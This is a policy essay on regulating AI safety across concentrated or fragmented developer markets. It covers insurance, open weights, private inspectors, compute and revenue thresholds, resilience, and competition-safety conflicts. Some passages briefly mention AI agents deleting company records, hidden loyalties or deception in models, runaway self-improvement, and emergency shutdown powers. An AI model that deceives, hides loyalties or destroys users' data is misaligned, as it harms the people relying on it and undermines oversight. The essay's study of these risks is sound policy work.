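A startup with $200 million in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Suppose it could halve that chance for $20 million a year. This would save the public $50 million a year on average, but it would save the startup only $1 million (0.5% of $200 million), because it can't lose more than its assets. So the startup doesn't spend the money. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Google has enough assets for liability to deter it. The problem is worst for small firms, and a fragmented market has many of them.

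Compulsory insurance can partly fix this. An insurer that charges the average cost of claims, and can check whether the startup has taken the precaution, would set these premiums:

| Cover the law requires | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

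The precaution pays for itself once the required cover reaches about $4 billion. The law has to require cover because a startup wouldn't choose to spend $100 million a year on full cover when its own expected loss is $2 million.

Insurers have limited assets too, and a trillion-dollar disaster would cost about as much as all the capital of America's property and casualty insurers. To stay solvent, insurers count on their customers' losses mostly coming at different times, but a flaw in a popular model could hit thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers also have no claims history from which to estimate the 1% in the example. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Governments could cover the largest losses, as some do for terrorism, but they would then have to work out the right premium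 themselves or leave developers underpaying for the risk.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats insurance as one of several market mechanisms that measure, price and reduce risk. For moderate harms, such as an agent deleting a company's records, the measurement may be most useful. Insurers would see claims from many developers and could refuse to cover a model that kept leading to claims.

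Open weights complicate liability further. A victim may not be able to prove which model a criminal used, or whether the developer or someone who later modified the model was at fault. An American court can award damages against a Chinese developer but may find no assets to seize. One answer is to hold hosting companies responsible. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Hosts are easy to find, and some are rich enough to pay large damages. They would probably drop the riskiest models, though this would not affect people who run models at home.

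### Standards and incident reports

A technical standard can also spread without a regulator enforcing it on each firm. Buyers write it into contracts, insurers ask for it, and courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care. American insurers helped pay for what became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when faulty electrical equipment was burning buildings down, and shops still look for its mark. But there is no test for deception in AI as good as a laboratory's test for whether a cable overheats. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company could hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model.

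When there are many developers, incident reporting works better if users and hosts can report too. One design to copy is the aviation system NASA has run since 1976, which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes the penalty, and people are more willing to talk to NASA because it has no power to punish anyone. An AI version could accept a report from a hospital about a model whose developer doesn't respond to messages.

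A report of a flaw would have to identify the affected model exactly. A digital fingerprint identifies an unmodified file, but any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, and thousands of modified copies may share one flaw. A warning also can't recall the copies, so the people running them have to read it and replace the model, much as they would install a security patch.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

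In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a way to get expert inspection without a huge public agency. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as an accident rate below some level, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete, which would give them reason to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay salaries that a ministry can't. They could also work in several countries. The proposal differs from self-regulation because the government would set the goals and could withdraw a licence.

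Bills in several American states build on this idea. California's SB 813, from 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI, and an early version would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits.

But developers would choose their own inspectors, and might choose the most lenient. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied this problem in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. The garages were private businesses licensed to enforce a public standard, much like the proposed AI regulators. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. Those garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

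The study compares garages in different markets and isn't an experiment. Garages that test cars for a small fixed fee also have little to compete on besides leniency, whereas an AI inspector could sell useful advice and would have more to lose from a scandal. But an AI inspector's customers would be far larger. Losing one driver matters little to a garage, while an AI inspector might depend on one developer for a fifth of its income. If certification also gave models legal protection, developers would have even more reason to choose a lenient inspector.

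Shopping around makes inspections less reliable even when the inspectors are honest. If each inspector has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, independently of the others, a developer that tries up to five has a 41% chance of finding one that misses it (1 − 0.9⁵). A shared register of failed inspections would stop developers from shopping around.

The best remedy is to take the choice of inspector away from the developer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. An AI law could copy the whole arrangement.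 Doing so would give up some of the competition Hadfield and Clark wanted, but inspectors could still compete on accuracy for a place in the pool. In the later *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets won't work in all circumstances.

### A code without penalties

After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's association launched a voluntary code called Responsible Care in 1988. It made the code's safety and environmental principles a condition of membership, but in the programme's early years there were no outside inspections and the association didn't expel members for ignoring it.

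In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps to improve their reputations. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

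The same two researchers found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. Members had their own reason to follow the advice on preventing explosions, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while most pollution drifts onto somebody else. An AI code would probably work the same way. Small developers might adopt shared methods for stopping agents from deleting files but ignore the ones for stopping customers from designing viruses. To change that, the code would need inspections, a real chance of expulsion, and customers who refused to buy from companies outside it.

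### Control through chips and cloud companies

However many developers there are, most get their computing power from the same few chip and cloud companies, and a large training run is hard to hide from a supplier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so finishing in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 of them, enough for a cloud company to notice. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Export controls take effect earlier, by limiting who can buy the chips.

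Under this kind of oversight, Google and Amazon would police developers that compete with them, and would learn a good deal about those rivals' plans. The oversight also pushes foreign developers towards other suppliers, such as Huawei.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Models are commonly shrunk to half a byte per parameter. At that size, a trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index in September, and the best that runs on one GPU scored 23 points below.

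A hardware supplier can see when someone is building a frontier model, but not when someone is using a published one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. Restricting chips is still a good way to slow development of the next model. Suppliers could also help prevent a large attack that needs thousands of copies of a model running at once, because it would require a lot of hardware.

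### For and against publishing weights

Open weights have real safety benefits, though people who want fewer dangerous models in circulation tend to treat them purely as a problem. Outside researchers can search an open model for hidden loyalties as freely as a regulator can, and no company can redact the results. Publishing the weights also spreads power, because a government or company would find it much harder to keep advanced AI to itself if hospitals, newspapers and rival states all had copies of something nearly as good. The OECD adds that open models lower the cost of entering the market and reduce dependence on a few providers.

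In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argued for open weights on similar grounds of competition, access and control. Most of the letter's backers have a business interest in open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes, and many want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed it.

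The case against publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. A company that finds criminals misusing a model on its own servers can quickly block them and fix the safeguard, but it can do neither once the weights are public. How much this matters depends on how much harm the model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon, so the two sides often disagree more about how dangerous current models are than about openness.

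Developers can make some dangerous abilities harder to restore. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the models' training data. The resulting models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such texts, far more than ordinary safeguards withstand. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and the method is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because good programmers need the same knowledge. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters.

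A developer could also sell access through its own servers for some months before publishing. If serious misuse appeared then, the developer could still decide not to publish.

American policy leaves most of this to the developers. The White House's testing framework is voluntary and covers closed models before release, and Axios reports that it does not restrict open models after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The administration has also considered banning particular Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. A ban could protect American companies from a model with a hidden flaw, but it would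 do little to stop criminals, who can download the same file from a server abroad.

### Making society harder to hurt

If dangerous models will be available anyway, the remaining option is to protect the things people might attack with them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences beyond aligning models and stopping their spread, though they still include alignment. The essay announces their new research organisation, which will work on resilience, so they have an interest in the subject seeming neglected.

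Resilience is attractive in a fragmented market because it works regardless of who built the model. If better security halves the share of attacks that succeed, it halves the damage from all 47 developers' models, including little-known ones. Taking one model off the market may achieve nothing, because attackers can switch to another.

Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, but whether this works depends on how quickly they can act. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, which gives defenders a few months' warning of what everyone will soon have. A software company can patch a flaw in days, but replacing the old computers inside hospital scanners or building vaccine factories takes years.

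Kapoor and colleagues think that human and organisational change, more than capability, will limit how fast AI transforms society. This is reassuring about how soon AI will upend most workplaces, but slow change would also delay defences. An electricity company that takes three years to adopt a new tool may take just as long to adopt a new protection, while a criminal gang can adopt new tools without a formal procurement process. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is already adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks.

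Money could speed up some of this. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to support protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, along with cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford much of their own. The foundation's support would be useful, but it is tied to a company whose products add to the risk, so there is reason to want public money too. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related harm and how well it could cope with that harm and adapt afterwards. A government could use these indicators to decide where to spend first.

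*Will AI resilience protect developing nations* argues that most developing countries won't have the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI by 2030, so better defences in rich countries don't justify incautious releases. A model published in California or Hangzhou can be used in Malawi the same day. Malawi would benefit most from defences that others can operate on its behalf. For example, if the companies that make synthetic DNA checked every order for dangerous sequences, they would protect even countries that have no biosecurity agency.

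## Designing rules when the future market is unknown

Legislatures take years to pass laws and agencies take years to hire experts, but the number of leading AI developers could change much sooner. Legislators therefore have to choose safety institutions before they know whether regulators will face one company, three or fifty. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. (One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers at OpenAI.)

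### Three packages and two markets

Suppose a legislature can choose among three packages of rules. Close supervision puts examiners inside the leading developers and requires permission for major releases. Dispersed tools include compulsory insurance, public incident reporting, and duties for chip and cloud companies. The mix combines smaller versions of both. The table shows the public's loss under each package, in invented units.

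| | Market concentrates | Market fragments | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close supervision | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Dispersed tools | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mix | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Regret is how much worse a package does than the best one for the market that develops. If the market fragments, close supervision loses 10 where dispersed tools would have lost 4, so its regret is 6. The mix is not the best choice in any market, but its regret is at most 1.

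If p is the chance that the market concentrates, the expected losses are

- close supervision: 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p
- dispersed tools: 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p
- mix: 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p

The mix has a lower expected loss than dispersed tools when p, the chance of concentration, is above 25%, and a lower expected loss than close supervision when p is below 5/6, or about 83%. A legislator who puts p at 40% and one who puts it at 75% should therefore vote for the same package.

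This result depends on the numbers in the table. The mix could do worse than the table assumes if neither half got enough staff. If its loss were 1.4 points higher in both markets, it would not be the best choice on average for any value of p, although it would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 2.4. Close supervision would beat the mix in both markets if it lost less than 5 points in a fragmented one. That could happen if it became much easier to apply to many firms, perhaps because AI did most of the examiners' work. Even with the original numbers, somebody who is 90% sure of concentration should choose close supervision.

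The table also assumes that the legislature can't change its choice later. If it could replace the wrong package after a quarter of the period, every regret would fall by three-quarters, to 1.5, 1 and 0.25. The first choice would matter much less, so rules that are easy to adjust are valuable even if nobody can predict the market any better.

### Gahntz's four markets

Considering only two possible markets is a big simplification. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four, based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

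| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | **Generic AI**: many developers sell cheap models, like medicines whose patents have expired | **Brent Crude AI**: a few huge producers sell nearly identical tokens, like oil |
| Distinct models | **Specialized Frontiers**: different developers lead in different fields | **Big AI**: each generation costs more, and only the richest companies can keep up |

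Specialized Frontiers doesn't fit either column of the loss table. There might be fifty important developers overall but only one with a leading biology model, and that developer might need its own examiner. Brent Crude AI may not last, because a price war could drive out most of the producers.

Gahntz argues that chip and computing providers win in all four scenarios. If so, duties on those companies are probably the rules in the mix least likely to be wasted, because the companies would hold much the same position in the market whichever scenario came true.

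Gahntz also lists policies that would help in all or most of the scenarios. Governments could require products to work together (interoperability), make it easier to change cloud providers, use public purchasing to support alternatives, and attach structural conditions to public spending on AI. Gahntz, a fellow at Mozilla writing in a personal capacity, mainly wants to stop a few companies from controlling the technology and its profits. A policy that achieves this might still do little for safety, or even harm it.

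Public purchasing looks useful whether few or many companies compete. A government can require outside testing and incident reports from any supplier, though it would have less bargaining power with only one. Gahntz also supports investment in open-source AI, which is harder to judge because it would spread power but could also add capable models that nobody can recall.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has run a similar exercise with five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. Its proposals for several futures include paying government AI experts nearly as much as industry does and using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers. These proposals relate more directly to safety, and a government with its own experts could also switch packages faster.

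### Whom the current laws cover

Under the main existing laws, whether a developer is covered depends largely on how many calculations were used to train its model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* describes. Developers of these models have extra duties, including risk assessment, security and incident reporting. These rules became enforceable in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* finds that the amendments did not roll back any rules already in force.

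California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers that meet the computing threshold but have less revenue have only basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing a short description of each model.

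New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November and that a similar Illinois law also starts in 2027.

The table applies these tests to five imaginary developers.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk rules | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations | Covered | All duties |
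| Startup with $200 million in revenue and a 2 × 10²⁶ model | Covered | Basic duties |
| Large company with a 3 × 10²⁵ model | Covered | Not covered |
| Efficient follower with a 3 × 10²⁴ model | Not covered automatically | Not covered |
| Company that only hosts other developers' models | Not covered | Not covered |

In a concentrated market, the first row would include nearly every developer that matters, so the thresholds would work well. The penalties are a bigger weakness. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. Anthropic earned $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original maximums were ten times as high.

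In a fragmented market, the other rows matter more. The efficient follower resembles DeepSeek, which trained the base model for R1 with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the total was about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

R1's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its capabilities or number of business users, but California and New York have no such power.

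An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act partly solved this problem. According to JD Supra, it covered models distilled from larger ones if the computing cost more than $5 million. It also counted a company as a large developer once it had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, even if it had no customers. New York dropped both tests when it amended the law to adopt California's definitions.

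Neither state law covers hosting companies, although they are easier to find than many small developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York doesn't count a company as a frontier developer if it only hosts, uses or builds on other companies' models.

### How quickly thresholds go out of date

A fixed computing threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. If a developer's training runs grow fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, a developer now at a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 20 months. By then the leaders may be far ahead, and the regulator will have to examine an additional company that isn't at the frontier.

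Meanwhile, better techniques let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says this efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. If efficiency doubled every eight months, which is closer to some estimates for language models, the same drop would take just over two years. The Reason Foundation favours light regulation, but this criticism is equally useful to people who want stricter rules.

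The EU's lower threshold already looks outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass it within months and reported that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. Current counts are unreliable. Tech Jack Solutions attributes an April count of 12 models to Epoch AI, while its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* relays a May count of over 30. Such a large increase in one month is implausible, so the counts probably used different criteria.

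The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ calculations when California passed its frontier AI law. Orrick expected more to follow (*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

Revenue tests also lag behind a company's growth. A company with $200 million in revenue in 2026 and $800 million in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing would never count, however good its models were.

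### What should trigger a duty

Capability is the most relevant trigger, because people care about what a model can do. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024 partly because it based strict standards on model size, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. Such rules would cover cheap rivals that the computing tests miss, so OpenAI also has a commercial reason to support them.

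Developers can't easily tell in advance whether a capability threshold will cover them, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. SB 53 requires the officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. A computing power threshold does better than a capability threshold on the first two points. A spending threshold is also easy to plan for, and it covers a well-funded laboratory that has no sales, though outsiders may struggle to separate AI research from the rest of a large company's budget.

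A law can cover only companies that meet all of its triggers, as a ballot measure proposed in California would have done. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a test of scale, such as valuation, capital raised or spending, followed by a capability threshold set by a new commission. Requiring both exempts small companies even when their models are dangerous.

The alternative is to use easily observed signals to decide whom to test, and the test results to decide who has expensive duties. High spending, a large training run or a surprisingly good benchmark score would each be enough to trigger testing. The benchmark signal would have triggered it for R1. This approach suits an unknown market better because, under the same law, a regulator would test three companies in a concentrated market and more in a fragmented one.

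### Thresholds that move

A threshold can also rise with the frontier. For example, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest known training run. If that run grew from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, the threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶. This would keep the number of companies under close supervision manageable.

A moving threshold makes sense for risks that only the most advanced developers create, such as runaway AI research. It makes less sense for misuse, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. Duties to prevent misuse should therefore apply above a fixed level of capability until society has better defences.

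SB 53's yearly review is meant to keep the law's definitions focused on developers at the frontier, which could mean raising the threshold and no longer covering developers that fall behind. Yet the law also states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it leaves that problem to future legislation.

### Reviews and standby powers

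California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, but it can't change them itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. If the department recommends a change in January and the legislature passes it that autumn, the new definition might apply from the following January. Followers have often caught up with a given capability in less than a year. New York's office will start publishing its recommended updates in 2028.

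An agency could adjust the thresholds faster than a legislature could, but companies planning a billion-dollar training run want to know which rules will apply to it. A sensible compromise would let the agency move a threshold within limits the legislature sets, with several months' notice except in an emergency.

Standby powers are another way to prepare for market conditions that may never arise. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes several that California's government recommended in November but that are not law. Under these recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified.

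An unused power imposes little burden, but the agency still needs staff who know how to use it. A shutdown order would work much better on a model that a company runs on its own servers than on one with open weights.

Legislators could write the switch between packages into the law. For instance, the law might require permits for internal models once one developer is a year ahead, and insurance once ten developers have models above some danger level. The lead would be hard to measure, since the best models may be secret.

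### Duties that follow the activity

A law can avoid part of the problem by attaching duties to activities instead of types of company. Whoever trains a dangerous model would have to protect its weights. Whoever hosts one would have to check for misuse and keep records, and whoever runs agents would have to report break-ins. A monopolist that did all three would have all the duties, while in a fragmented market they might be split among three companies.

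This works without a forecast, but after an accident each company could blame another, so the law would have to assign responsibility for the connections between them. The regulator would also have more companies to check.

### How the rules change the market

Safety rules also affect how many firms survive in the market that legislators are trying to predict. Compliance adds to each developer's fixed cost, which lowers the number of firms a market can support, √(S/F) in the Cournot example. Adding $100 million a year to a fixed cost of $19.4 billion makes almost no difference. But suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on cheaper models, and developing one costs $200 million a year. The same $100 million would then reduce the number of firms from about seven to fewer than six, and $500 million would reduce it to fewer than four.

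California's recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of a model's development. These would help with dangerous developers too small for SB 53 to cover, but could heavily burden harmless ones. Exempting small firms lowers that burden, and the EU has extended its exemptions to somewhat larger companies, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. But an exemption gives a company near the size limit a reason to stay small, and may leave a dangerous model untested.

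A better approach would keep the tests and change who pays for them. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York already charges large developers for the cost of running its AI office. A similar fee, based on revenue, could pay for testing small developers' models. The fee would hardly affect market entry, although a monopolist would pay nearly all of the cost.

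These effects also complicate the loss table. Suppose close supervision itself made concentration 20 percentage points more likely. Its expected loss would fall from 10 − 8p to 8.4 − 8p, and it would beat the mix once p passed 57% instead of 83%. The whole improvement would come from supervision helping to create the market it was designed for. A legislature that disliked monopoly for other reasons would have to add monopoly's other harms to the table.

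### Interoperability and the length of leads

Interoperability rules push the market the other way by making it easier for customers to switch providers. They could require AI developers to let customers move an agent's memory, instructions and working records to a competitor in a usable format. Cloud computing rules can also make switching easier. CERRE's *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector* (2025) examines barriers to switching computing providers, including the egress fees customers pay to move their data out. From January 12, 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers for switching.

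Easier switching also makes a regulator's threat to suspend a dangerous model more believable. But customers could also more easily leave a careful developer because its model refused too many requests. An agent's records may contain passwords and permissions that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The rules should therefore let customers take their data but make them grant permissions again at the new provider.

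Breaking up a leading developer would be riskier. If two successors started with the same models and equally good researchers, neither would have a lead that gave it extra time for safety work. Separating a developer from its parent's cloud business wouldn't create that problem, since only one company would have the model.

How much subsidies for rivals narrow the lead depends on who gets them. Helping the second-placed developer go from eight months behind to three would cut the lead by five months, but it wouldn't change if the subsidy moved another company from two years behind to one. Public computing for researchers wouldn't necessarily change it either. SB 53 set up a group to plan such a programme, CalCompute.

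### When competition and safety authorities disagree

A competition authority wants customers to have alternatives, while a safety authority's aim is to reduce the risk of disaster. They would often agree, for instance in opposing a merger between the leader and its closest rival, but they could easily issue conflicting orders.

| Decision | Likely concern of the competition authority | Likely concern of the safety authority |
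|---|---|---|
| A leader offers a new model only to chosen partners | The partners gain an unfair advantage | A wider release could help criminals |
| A leader refuses to sell access to rivals | Rivals can't build competing products | Rivals could distil the model |
| A developer publishes its weights | A ban would protect the leaders | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A failing developer looks for a buyer | The leader buys it cheaply | A careless buyer gets the weights |

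The failing developer may be the most urgent of these. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first. A bankruptcy court would normally try to get the best price for creditors, and the highest bidder might be the market leader or a company with poor security. The two authorities could agree in advance on which kinds of buyer would be acceptable and who would guard the weights during the sale.

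The review of American bank mergers is a model for this sort of cooperation. A bank regulator normally asks the Justice Department for a report on competition before deciding, and the department then has a short period to sue. The regulator can move faster if a bank is about to fail. Britain has gone further in specifying which regulator prevails when they disagree. Its Prudential Regulation Authority, which keeps banks sound, has a secondary objective of promoting competition, and can stop the Financial Conduct Authority from taking certain actions that would threaten financial stability.

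An AI safety authority could have a similar veto over competition remedies, such as an order to give rivals access to a dangerous model. But a dominant developer would have a strong reason to capture that authority. The law should make each veto temporary and require the authority to publish its reasons. When several rules are equally safe, the law should also require the authority to choose the one that makes it easiest for new firms to enter the market.

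The authorities would also need to share information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's AI office may already pass incident reports to other government bodies. A competition authority could use such reports to learn which companies have powerful unreleased models, and could provide figures on sales, funding and planned mergers in return. Together, the authorities could publish a yearly count of the developers within six months of the frontier, with secret models included in the total but not named.
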